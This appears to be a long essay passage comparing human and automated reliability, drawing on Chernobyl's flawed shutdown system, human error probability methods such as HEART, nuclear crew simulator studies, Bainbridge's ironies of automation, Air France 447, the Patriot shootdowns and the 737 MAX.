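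Psychologists at a Soviet laboratory called Prognoz studied Chernobyl's staff and described a mature and stable group, no better or worse than the staff of other Soviet plants. Some of the data came from after the accident, which could have affected the results, but the finding makes it harder to blame the accident on an exceptionally careless crew. The commission points instead to bonuses and penalties that favoured production over safety, and to a long-standing habit of meeting targets regardless of the consequences.

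The operators also received misleading feedback. Each time they withdrew rods, they saw the power stop falling, as they wanted, but could not see that they were also strengthening the effect of steam and turning the emergency shutdown into a hazard. Meshkati observes that people cannot correct an error in time when its effects are neither observable nor reversible. Operators can learn from a control that responds badly, but these controls seemed to respond well until the last few seconds.

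Meshkati also cites Reason's argument that operators have to deal with emergencies the designers did not foresee. This is a good reason to keep people in control rooms, but it doesn't quite describe Chernobyl, where the designers knew about the danger and hadn't disclosed it.

### The warnings from Leningrad and Ignalina

On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK plant, near Leningrad, released radioactive material. It was officially blamed on a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. The Soviet commission doubts this, because the experts who reviewed the reactor's safety afterwards concentrated on its design. In 1976 they called for urgent work on the effect of steam, and the Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, which the plants didn't get until after Chernobyl. The Leningrad operators had also been running well below a margin of 15 rods, so it would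 have helped Chernobyl's staff to know what happened there, but nobody told Chernobyl's staff the real causes.

Physicists found the fault in the rods at the end of 1983, while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to the commission, start-up tests revealed the same effect in Chernobyl's fourth reactor, the one that later exploded. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown after a drop to half power might speed up the reaction. It proposed redesigning the rods and, in the meantime, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn.

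The chief designer then wrote to all the RBMK plants that he intended to impose such a limit, with no more than 150 rods fully withdrawn and the others at least half a metre into the core. He never did, and the matter was apparently forgotten. The panel found a widespread belief that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

The limit might not have prevented the accident anyway. The commission calculated that it would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, fewer than the 8 at the time of the accident. Even after discovering the fault, the designers had not worked out where the shutdown stopped being safe.

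As at Davis-Besse, people elsewhere in the industry had recognised a danger and failed to tell the operators who would face it. But at Chernobyl the danger came from the reactor's own safety system, which only the designers could have corrected.

### A shutdown that worked only in the intended state

The emergency shutdown was a simple piece of automation. Once a person or a sensor had triggered it, motors released the rods and the same sequence followed every time. Its effect depended on how many rods were already in the core, as calculations after the accident showed:

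| Reactivity margin | Effect of an emergency shutdown |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | A strong slowing of the reaction |
| About 15 rods | Only a weak slowing in the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | The reaction speeds up for the first eight seconds |

This is an unusually dangerous form of brittleness. Many automated systems stop working at the limits of the conditions they can handle, but this shutdown system increased the reaction it was meant to stop. Its past successes had not revealed the problem, because most shutdowns had taken place with enough rods in the core. Every RBMK had rods of the same basic design, so the same failure could have happened at any of them.

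The operators' actions do not fully explain the accident, because the commission found that the reactor could have reached much the same state without any operator's involvement. If a fault at full power had triggered an automatic reduction to 200–300 megawatts, xenon could have brought the margin down from 26 rods to below 15 in about an hour. Any further shutdown, whether automatic or manual, could then have led to a similar accident. The case is hypothetical, but it means that replacing the operators with a program that followed the same procedures would not have removed the danger.

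A different kind of automation could have helped by shutting the reactor down whenever the margin fell to 15, while the rods could still slow the reaction. The crew could not then have gone on to withdraw nearly all of them. The designers instead relied on the operators to maintain the margin, without giving them an alarm or even a gauge for it. The commission criticises the designers' "deep faith in the operator's complete reliability". Machines are better than people at enforcing a known limit on something nobody can see, provided the limit is set correctly.

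The operators' failure unfolded much more slowly than the reactor's. The crew took almost a day to bring the reactor to its final state, and at several points someone who understood the danger could have stopped them. The power surge took a few seconds, which left no time for anyone to intervene. A person lowering the control rods one at a time might have noticed the power rising and stopped, but the system moved them all at once.

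So Chernobyl is weaker support than it seems for the argument that human operators fail as badly as automated systems. The operators made serious errors in a state they didn't understand, which counts against trusting people to cope with surprise. But the reactor's automatic protection also failed in that state, more suddenly and with worse results. The design deserves more of the blame, because it made an ordinary-looking shortcut catastrophic and the people responsible for the design had been warned. The accident still required the crew's actions, since the shutdown button would have stopped the reactor safely if they had kept a normal reactivity margin.

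### How the RBMK reactors changed

The authorities announced the main technical changes to the remaining RBMK reactors within six weeks of the accident. The commission treats this speed as evidence that the designers already knew what was wrong. The panel describes the changes in INSAG-7, though mostly from what Soviet officials had told it:

- Engineers added up to 90 fixed absorbers to each core and switched to more enriched fuel, which reduced the void coefficient.
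- New control rods had longer absorbing sections and no longer left a column of water beneath the graphite. They took 12 seconds to go in fully, down from 18.
- A separate fast shutdown system, with 24 rods, could act in less than 2.5 seconds.
- The usual reactivity margin rose to 43–48 rods, with shutdown required at 30 instead of 15, and the control room gained a display of the margin.
- Operators now needed two keys to bypass the emergency protection, and could no longer run the reactor steadily below 700 megawatts.

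The new rods and absorbers make the reactor safer even if an operator breaks a rule. The higher margin and the ban on low power still depend on people following instructions, but breaking them would now be less likely to end in disaster. Officials from the Kurchatov Institute acknowledged that "the safety of nuclear power plants cannot be based on instructions".

The panel warned that the void coefficient would rise again if plants used the richer fuel to go longer between refuellings, which would undo some of this progress. Keeping the reactors within their new limits therefore depended on managers as well as on operators and machines.

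## How sharply does human performance fall in unfamiliar conditions?

The crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both failed in situations they had never met. But those accidents are remembered because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often operators fail when something unfamiliar happens. Engineers have tried to find out by assigning a probability of error to each task an operator performs, and by putting trained crews in simulators with emergencies that the written procedures don't fit.

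### How analysts estimate the chance of an error

Human reliability analysis treats the operator as another component that can fail. An analyst breaks the operator's job into tasks, such as reading a gauge or opening a valve, and assigns each task a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at it on one occasion. These probabilities go into the same risk calculation as the failure rates of pumps and valves.

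The first widely used method was THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Alan Swain developed at Sandia Laboratories for the NRC. The analyst divides a task into small steps, finds an error probability for each one, and allows for the chance that somebody catches the error. Suppose a worker connects a hose wrongly on 0.3% of occasions, and an equally reliable colleague checks the work. If their errors are independent, both will miss a bad connection on 0.0009% of occasions. If the analyst instead assumes that the colleague misses half of the worker's errors, perhaps because both misread the same label, the figure is 0.15%, more than 160 times higher.

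SPAR-H, a later method developed for the NRC by the Idaho National Laboratory, starts from a baseline error probability for the type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as stress.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, works in a similar way and is not specific to nuclear plants. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985, and Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked it against 30 years of later research. It has nine general types of task, each with its own base probability, and a list of conditions that make errors more likely. Each condition has a maximum effect. These are some of them, including the changes that Bell and Williams recommend:

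| Condition | Maximum effect on the chance of error |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity with the task | × 17 |
| Time pressure | × 11 |
| Distraction or interruption | × 4 |
| Time of day (worst at about 3 a.m.) | × 2.4 |
| High emotional stress | × 2 |
| Boredom | × 1.4 |
| Each 24 hours of lost sleep | × 1.2 |

Both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl happened in the small hours, but on these figures the hour mattered far less than the unfamiliarity.

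### A HEART calculation

A condition may apply only in part, so the analyst judges what share of its maximum effect is present. The usual formula for the multiplier is:

(maximum effect − 1) × share that applies + 1

Suppose a task has a base probability of 0.003, or about one failure in 333 attempts (a figure chosen for illustration). The operator is completely unfamiliar with the task, so the first multiplier is the full 17. Time is short but not desperately so, and the analyst judges that half the effect of time pressure applies. That gives (11 − 1) × 0.5 + 1 = 6. The chance of failure is then:

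0.003 × 17 × 6 = 0.306

The operator who fails 0.3% of the time under good conditions (*a*) now fails about 31% of the time (*b*), roughly a hundred times as often. If these figures are anywhere near right, people have a competence envelope too, and their performance drops steeply outside it.

The result depends heavily on multiplying the two effects, but Bell and Williams refer to "the additive nature of how elements combine". If the analyst adds the increases instead, the chance of failure is 0.003 × (1 + 16 + 5), or 6.6%, which is 22 times the base rather than 102 times. Multiplication also can't be right in every case, because enough bad conditions would push the probability above 1. In this example, full unfamiliarity, full time pressure and full distraction would give 2.24.

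A large drop is not necessarily an abrupt one. This table uses the same base of 0.003 and multiplies the effects, but varies the share that applies:

| Share of the maximum effect | Chance of failure with unfamiliarity alone | With equal shares of unfamiliarity and time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 1.5% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 16.2% |
| 75% | 3.9% | 33.2% |
| 100% | 5.1% | 56.1% |

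HEART's formula assumes that a condition present at half strength has half the effect, so the performance it predicts falls steeply but smoothly, with no sudden failure like the one in Ariane 5's number conversion. Nobody found this smooth decline by observing people, so HEART can suggest how far human performance might fall, but not whether it falls gradually or suddenly.

### How good are the numbers?

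The evidence behind the multipliers is thin in places. Bell and Williams assessed some 25,000 papers and found 180 with error data that met their standards. They left 32 of the 38 original conditions unchanged, in some cases only because no new study contradicted the old figure. They found one new study on the effect of an unnecessary extra team member. In that study, people were 1.29 times as likely to fail a driving test when another person was present.

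The figure for stress is particularly doubtful. Bell and Williams cite experiments in which stressed or anxious people made between 1.02 and 2.2 times as many errors as others. They raised their maximum multiplier for stress from 1.3 to 2 and say it may need to be higher still. Experimenters cannot ethically reproduce the fear of a real nuclear accident, so the true effect could be much larger.

Bell and Williams also used expert judgement to set each maximum, looking at where the data clustered and estimating the worst case. The multipliers are therefore closer to a pessimistic limit than to an average. Other methods also depend on judgement. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still lists scarce data and reliance on experts among the field's main problems.

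In *International HRA Empirical Study*, Lois, Dang and colleagues tested several methods of predicting crew performance by comparing the predictions with how crews performed in a simulator. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study*, by Liao, Forester and colleagues, describes a later American study that used the same approach to confirm and extend the findings. According to Bell and Williams, validation studies, including the second phase of the international study, found that HEART's results broadly correlate with known data and are as informative as those of more complicated methods.

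That is encouraging, but Williams invented HEART, and his company helped pay for the review. A broad correlation is also limited evidence that the estimates are accurate, because a method that overstated every probability tenfold would still rank the tasks in the right order and correlate perfectly with the true probabilities.

Simulator studies are also too small to check the low probabilities. If 11 crews attempt a task with a true failure rate of 0.3%, there is a 97% chance that none of them fails, and the result would probably be the same if the true rate were ten times lower. High probabilities are easier to test, because if the true rate were 31%, the chance of seeing no failures among 11 crews would be only about 2%. So simulator studies can show roughly how people perform in difficult conditions, but not how far that is below their normal performance.

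An analyst can only assign a probability to a task that somebody has listed. Before 1979, an analyst could have looked up the chance that a crew would cut the emergency injection because of a misleading water level only if someone had already thought of that sequence. HEART's multiplier for unfamiliarity covers tasks that are new to the operator but known to the analyst, so it doesn't cover unanticipated conditions, which are new to both.

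### Emergencies that the procedures did not fit

*An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies* (Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, 1994) came closer to testing how people handle surprise. The researchers designed nuclear emergencies in which following the written procedures would not be enough. They did so because some people thought that operators, who must follow these highly prescriptive procedures in an emergency, needed to do nothing else.

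Up to 11 crews at each of two plants took part during their regular training, on simulators that closely copied their own control rooms. Most crews had four or five members. Some were working shift crews, and others were made up of administrative staff who kept up their operating licences. The researchers analysed videos of 38 runs and recorded every action the crews took that was not in the procedures.

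Three of the four scenarios show how far crews worked out the hidden problem:

| Scenario | Crews analysed | What they had to work out | Crews that did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak into a low-pressure cooling system | 11 | One leak explained the alarms in two buildings | 8 |
| The same leak, spreading to a further cooling system | 9 | The water was getting through a particular heat exchanger | 5 |
| Loss of feedwater with a leaking relief valve | 8 | Steam was escaping from the pressurizer | 5 |

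In the leak scenarios, water escaped from the reactor loop into a system built for much lower pressure. A relief valve on that system discharged into a tank inside the reactor building, and the tank burst, so the alarms made it look like an ordinary leak inside the building. At the first plant, a pipe then broke in a separate building. The crews reached a step that required them to find and isolate the leak, with no instructions on how to do it. All 11 crews used drawings of the pipework to trace where the water could be coming from. Two came to believe there were two separate leaks, and one only ever had a vague idea that something was wrong with the low-pressure system.

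The second plant had a procedure for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews could not reach it by following the steps they were given. Six had already passed the step that checked for radiation in the other building when the radiation appeared, as the researchers had planned. One of the five crews that identified the heat exchanger did so after the instructor told them, so the table slightly overstates the crews' performance. Still, at least seven of the nine took action to isolate it, some by working through a checklist for the affected cooling system. At least two crews therefore took the right action without having identified the heat exchanger.

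One crew at the second plant got caught in a loop. The procedure required them to turn off most of the injection pumps because pressure was rising. Pressure then fell, which sent them back to an earlier procedure that required turning the pumps back on. Pressure rose again, and Roth and colleagues point out that this cycle could have continued indefinitely. The crew's technical adviser noticed and worked out how to reach the procedure for cooling the reactor down. Another crew found a mistake in the written procedure that would have sent them to instructions for a different accident, so the supervisors agreed to ignore that step. A program that followed the same procedures literally would have repeated the loop and obeyed the faulty step.

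This is good evidence of what Woods calls graceful extensibility. The crews extended their performance to situations the rules didn't cover, and most got at least partway to a solution.

### The relief valve again

The third scenario closely resembled Three Mile Island. A pressurizer relief valve leaked although its indicator showed it closed, and the water level in the pressurizer eventually rose while the pressure fell. The crews were busy with the loss of feedwater, and their procedures contained no guidance on the leak.

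One crew noticed the level rising and reasoned that steam must be escaping from the top of the pressurizer. They decided to close the block valve within about five minutes of the first odd reading. Another crew saw the same signs but never connected them. Ten minutes after noticing the high level, they were considering a leaking pump seal as the explanation.

Five of the eight crews recognised the leak. Four of them closed the block valve, but the fifth left it open because the supervisor worried that he might not be able to reopen it. The four crews closed the valve much faster than the crew at Three Mile Island, who took 2 hours and 22 minutes, but the comparison is unfair to the 1979 crew. The industry had since spent years teaching operators about that accident, so a stuck relief valve was no longer a new idea, and these crews also had an instrument that showed the water level in the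 reactor vessel. Even so, three of the eight crews missed the leak, which is more worrying.

The same scenario exposed a different weakness. An earlier step had required the crews to block the automatic emergency injection, but a written caution allowed them to start it by hand if conditions got worse. When they did, six of the eight crews discussed injection. Only one decided in favour, and its technical adviser said to wait. Four of the others decided against it because they could find no procedure telling them to do it. In the debriefings, six of the eight crews said they believed they had to wait until the plant reached an explicit limit.

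There was a reasonable case for waiting, because injection would have made it harder to restore feedwater. But Roth and colleagues found little sign that the crews had weighed that trade-off. The crews were allowed to use their judgement but didn't realise it. Trained operators can follow rules as literally as a machine does, at least when they think the rules forbid them to act.

### How often did the crews fail?

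Roth and colleagues say that in each scenario at least one crew had difficulty finding the problem and dealing with it, and they put this at about 10% of crews. In the table above, the crew did not fully work out the hidden problem in 10 of the 28 runs (36%). This figure is higher mostly because it includes many crews that still did something useful about the problem.

That 36% is close to the 31% from the HEART example only by coincidence, because the researchers deliberately chose hard scenarios and the HEART example used an illustrative base. More importantly, nobody ran an easier version of the same emergencies for comparison. The study therefore gives a rough idea of *b* for these crews, but without *a* it can't measure how far their performance fell.

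The crews also had advantages over operators in a real accident. They knew they were in a study of challenging emergencies, so they expected trouble, and nobody's life was at risk. They were licensed teams with a technical adviser, so the results may not apply to a driver alone in a car.

The differences between crews are as informative as the averages. In the first scenario, eleven crews from one plant, with the same training and procedures, faced nearly the same emergency. Eight explained it and three did not. Eleven copies of a fixed program given the same readings would all have succeeded or all have failed. This variation is useful where one crew can check another, but it disappeared when the crews had to decide about injection, because nearly all had the same idea of what the rules allowed. That looks like a common-cause failure in people, like those at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island.

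### Fixation, attention and wrong mental models

Three mechanisms help explain why people do so much worse on unfamiliar problems. One is fixation, in which people settle on a first diagnosis and interpret later evidence to fit it, as the Three Mile Island crew did with the hot pipe below the relief valve.

Some of this persistence is reasonable. In the feedwater scenario, the crew's own efforts to cool the plant could explain the first drop in pressure. Suppose a crew is 95% sure of that explanation and gives a leak a 5% chance. The level then rises while the pressure falls, which is, say, ten times as likely if there is a leak. The crew should now put the chance of a leak at about 34%, so they should still favour their first explanation. A newcomer who started at 50% and saw the same evidence would be about 91% sure of a leak. Fixation means revising less than the evidence warrants, but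 a crew that revises correctly can also look fixated for a while.

The example also suggests why it helps to have someone new look at the problem. In the first leak scenario, five of the 11 crews began with an implausible explanation. Three later replaced it with a better one, and each time someone other than the person who suggested the first explanation proposed the new one. However, a newcomer helps only if they think differently from the crew, and those who joined the Three Mile Island crew did not.

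Expectations can also help a crew. At the second plant, five of the nine crews realised early that they didn't have an ordinary leak, because the humidity and radiation they expected in the reactor building were missing. Someone with no theory about the leak would have had no reason to notice their absence.

The second mechanism is narrowed attention. People under stress tend to concentrate on whatever seems most urgent and miss things at the edge of the task. The simulator study did not measure stress, but six of its 11 crews were unaware of the alarm that was the clearest early sign of the first leak. It sounded within about 30 seconds of the reactor shutting down, among many other alarms. In one of those six crews, somebody had called the alarm out, but nobody remembered it in the debriefing.

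Following the procedures also takes up attention. In an earlier and much smaller study from the same project, two-person teams of instructors and a diagnostic computer program each dealt with the same kind of leak. The program detected disturbances sooner and followed up their implications more thoroughly. The instructors tried to diagnose the problem, but mainly when the procedures left them time.

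A crew can divide the work so that one person follows the procedure while another investigates, but then they have to talk to each other. In the crew that had the most trouble at the second plant, the shift supervisor noticed that the tank had burst but never told the operator directing the response. Research for the NRC suggests that communication training makes such breakdowns less likely under stress.

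The third mechanism, a wrong mental model, is the hardest to correct. A mental model is a person's understanding of how the plant works, and people use it to decide what a reading means. A panel of the National Academies, writing about nuclear safety after Three Mile Island, distinguishes two kinds of surprise. In a situational surprise, the event is unexpected but people can work out a response from what they already know. In a fundamental surprise, they discover that their beliefs don't match reality, and they may not know enough to explain what is happening or deal with it. The panel counts Three Mile Island as a fundamental surprise.

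The simulated emergencies were mostly situational surprises. The combination of faults was new to the crews, but each fault was familiar, and the drawings they had contained most of what they needed. A majority of crews coped, which is better than the two famous accidents would suggest. This result is much weaker evidence about how crews handle fundamental surprises like the one at Chernobyl, where the operators' drawings did not show how a low reactivity margin affected the emergency shutdown.

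## Does automation itself make operators fail when they must take over?

The simulator crews were already running their plants when the trouble started. Many other operators mostly watch a machine and act only when it reaches its limits. This transfer of control from automation to a person is called a takeover. If long hours of watching make operators worse at taking over, some of the failures blamed on them result partly from the role automation gives them.

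Strauch (2017), a retired accident investigator, writes in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* that after the Three Mile Island nuclear plant accident, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators from such systems. He counts Bainbridge's 1983 paper among the works that explained why this would make matters worse.

### Bainbridge's argument

A designer who thinks operators are unreliable will automate as much as possible. Bainbridge points out that the operator is then left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also monitor the machine. The leftover tasks may have little in common, and the designer may have given little thought to helping the operator do them. The designer's own errors also remain in the system.

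Operators lose manual skill when automation controls the plant for them. When experienced operators move a plant from one level of output to another, they make few adjustments and the plant settles quickly. Novices overcorrect, so the output swings to either side of the target. The difference lies largely in knowing how far to move a control and when, and this skill fades without practice. After months of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like a novice. If the output starts to swing, the operator also can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.

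Operators' knowledge also fades when they don't use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have the same skills.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over quickly must act on much less information.

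Constant watching is unlikely to solve that problem, because experiments on vigilance show that even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

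Checking the machine's decisions is even harder, and Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task". If a company installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong with the process. They then need more skill and a lighter workload than usual, but are likely to have the opposite.

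Operators get less practice at taking over as the machine becomes more reliable. Suppose an operator works 1,800 hours a year for 40 years (the figures are invented). If the machine needs a takeover once in 10,000 hours on average, the operator will face about seven in a career. If it needs one once in 100,000 hours, about half of all operators will retire without facing one. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

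### Does monitoring make people worse?

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, which had mixed results. Strauch cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected failures better when they controlled a system by hand than when they monitored an automated one. Bainbridge reports that Ephrath and Young found people performed better with manual control when there was a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. In another study, pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when the abnormal conditions were outside the aircraft, but more when the aircraft had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think.

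These results suggest that automation helps most when people are busy. When they are not, it can make them less involved and so less likely to notice a fault.

### The flight-planning experiment

Over-reliance is a separate problem, because it can affect people who are alert and have plenty of time. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person in the loop as the typical "safety valve" for brittle software. The same researchers had already tested how well this works. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, to reroute simulated flights around bad weather. They randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions of a planning program:

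- In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time.
- In the on-request version, pilots could also ask the computer to find a route that met limits they had set on turbulence and rain.
- In the automatic version, the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

All the pilots faced the same four situations. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers expected the computer to go wrong. It treated weather forecasts as certain, so it suggested an eastern route between two severe storms that could have grown together, although a western route was better. The table compares this with the first situation, in which the computer's route was reasonable.

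| Pilots who chose the computer's route | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable route (first situation) | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Poor route (third situation) | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in the first row is too large to attribute to chance. The second row matters more here but is weaker evidence, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for it. The sketching and automatic groups had five pilots between them who chose the poor route. If the version made no difference, at least four of those five would still be in the automatic group about 15% of the time.

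The pilots in the automatic group explored alternatives to the computer's suggestion. Nine of the ten worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five in the sketching group. Several of them drew the better western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and chose the computer's suggestion without considering that the forecast might be wrong. One said afterwards that he preferred the western route he had rejected.

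The first situation suggests why sketching helped. Pilots who drew a route one leg at a time had to zoom in on the map, where they could see how close the next leg came to the storm. This led them to ask what would happen if the storm moved. Pilots who received a finished route usually looked at it on the national map and concluded it was fine. The researchers had predicted something like this effect in general terms, but had not foreseen it here.

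Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second situation, four of the ten sketching pilots went south into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer. At most one of the 20 pilots with computer suggestions did so. In the third, one sketching pilot went around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route required, and another chose the poor eastern route without prompting.

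The suggestions seem to have improved decisions when the computer was right and worsened them when it was wrong, so a supervisor who sees the machine's answer first is not an independent check on it. In the notation used earlier, the suggestions reduced *a* for the pilot and computer together and probably increased *b*.

### The loss of Air France flight 447

An Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic early on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The fullest account is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation authority.

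At about two in the morning the captain went to rest, which was normal on a long flight, and left two copilots in the cockpit. The younger, aged 32, was flying and had 807 hours on this type of aircraft. The older had about 4,500, but had just come back from a break and said he had "dozed".

About eight minutes later, ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The autopilot could not work with inconsistent speeds, so it disconnected, and the automatic thrust control disconnected soon after. The flight computers also switched to a mode called alternate law, which does not fully protect the aircraft against a stall.

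An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the younger copilot raised it to 11 degrees within ten seconds. He also moved the stick from side to side, almost as far as it would go, to stop the aircraft rolling. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000, losing speed. The older copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The younger copilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb.

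The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and lasted 54 seconds. The younger copilot set maximum thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The older one took the controls, but the younger one took them back almost at once without saying so.

The captain returned just over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was soon falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up, at an angle of attack of more than 40 degrees. The stall warning then stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled, because the computers had begun to treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning could not sound without them. When the younger copilot finally lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. The crew never diagnosed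 the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

BEA simulated the first 54 seconds and found that if the pilots had not touched the controls, the aircraft would have gradually rolled to the left but hardly changed its altitude or nose angle. So at first, doing nothing would have been better than what the copilot did.

### How far does automation explain the crash?

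Parts of the accident fit Bainbridge's account closely. The younger copilot's side-to-side corrections resemble those of the novice who sends a plant into oscillation. BEA attributes them to surprise and to the time he needed to adapt to flying by hand at high altitude, with unfamiliar control responses. All three pilots had practised with unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the 2008–2009 training season, but BEA also cites a lack of practical training in flying by hand at high altitude. It looks more as if the copilots had never fully acquired this skill than as if they had lost it, but the cause is similar, because pilots get little practice at something the autopilot normally does.

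Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and the autopilot did, with a visual signal and a loud alarm. But the pilots did not know why it had disconnected, and the displays gave them little help. The message screen listed a maximum speed but no minimum, and nothing on it indicated a fault in the speed readings. BEA thinks this could lead a crew to fear flying too fast and so to raise the nose.

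The stall warning was unlikely to correct that impression. The BEA cites research showing that people under a heavy workload can fail to respond to an alarm that conflicts with what they see. In similar incidents, almost all the crews who heard the warning found it surprising and irrelevant.

Other causes had little to do with automation. The captain had left no specific instructions about the stormy region ahead and had implicitly put the less experienced copilot, who was already anxious about the weather, in charge. The accident also doesn't fit Bainbridge's point about current knowledge very well. The older copilot had been back in the cockpit for only about ten minutes, yet he was the one who noticed the climb.

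BEA also examined 13 other cases in which aircraft of the same family showed unreliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected every time, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. BEA found no sign that any of the crews had followed the official procedure. In a further incident, on a flight by the airline TAM in 2003, both pilots reacted to the disconnection by pulling the nose up, one as far as the stick would go, but the aircraft's altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The first reaction on flight 447 was not unique to that crew, but keeping the nose up for so long was much more unusual.

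The BEA could study only incidents with enough data, so these cases can't give a reliable failure rate. They show that an abrupt handover alone is not enough to cause a crash. They also make flight 447 an awkward example for the argument that humans fail just as badly as automation, because the autopilot stopped working in all of these cases and the crew failed in only one.

### The Patriot shootdowns

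Training had taught the Patriot crews in Iraq to rely on the machine. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that engineers adapted the system's automatic mode from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Early studies found that mode too brittle for Patriot's more crowded airspace, and crews were at first told not to use it. But after Patriot was used against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the Army came to trust the automatic mode, and then reduced both the training and the experience level of its crews.

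In the first shootdown of 2003, the system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar, and the crew shot it down. Commanders then kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired. That safeguard failed on 2 April, in the loss of the F-18 described earlier. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" had meant to prepare them, not to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was hindsight bias, since both crews had done what they were trained to do.

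Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has some stake in this explanation. But the Army's own inquiry also criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. Hawley argues that such training makes operators brittle in the same sense as the software. His argument is important support for the view that humans fail as badly as automated systems, though it attributes the operators' brittleness to how their organisation trained them. Longer and harder training might have helped, but Hawley has come to doubt that even well-trained people can reliably supervise such a fast system. He also does not expect drivers of self-driving cars to take control quickly and smoothly when something unusual happens.

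### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the nose down when a sensor showed too high an angle of attack. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings made it push the nose down repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the fault within seconds and correct it with an existing procedure, but the pilots' manual did not describe MCAS before the first crash. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off.

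Bainbridge had set out a rule for such cases 35 years earlier. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut down a process by hand. If a failure takes only seconds and gives no warning, the response has to be automatic, and if engineers cannot make that response reliable, they should not build a system whose failure would be unacceptable. For failures between these extremes, well-practised manual responses can give operators more time, but only if they rehearse often in a realistic simulator. The Lion Air pilots could not have rehearsed this way because Boeing told airlines about the software involved only after the crash.

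### Was manual operation any better?

Defenders of automation can reply that people had a worse record when they did everything by hand. Pilots flying manually get tired, misread instruments and make slips on ordinary flights, and an autopilot prevents many of these errors. On this view, a few botched takeovers are acceptable because there are far fewer routine accidents.

This may well be right about the total number of accidents, but it doesn't refute Bainbridge. In an invented example, an airline industry makes 10 million flights, of which 1,000 involve an emergency that automation can't handle. Crews flying by hand crash on one in 100,000 ordinary flights and in 10% of emergencies. With automation, they crash on one in a million ordinary flights but in 15% of emergencies, because they are out of practice.

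| | Flying by hand | Automation with takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents on ordinary flights | 100 | 10 |
| Accidents in emergencies | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 160 |

Automation saves 40 flights overall, although it makes crews 50% more likely to crash in an emergency. It would stop being worthwhile only if crews failed in more than 19% of emergencies. Automation also raises the share of accidents that happen in emergencies, from half in manual flying to 94% when crews have to take over from automation. Someone who read only the accident reports would conclude that people had become the weak point, even though a third of those emergency accidents would not have happened to crews who had stayed in practice.

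The right failure rate to use depends on the question. An airline deciding whether to rely on its pilots as a backup should use 15%, because that is how often its own crews will fail. Someone asking how well people cope with emergencies in general should use 10%, because the other five percentage points come from the monitoring role. The parity argument is about people in general, but the evidence for it is often failures by people who had spent most of their time monitoring.

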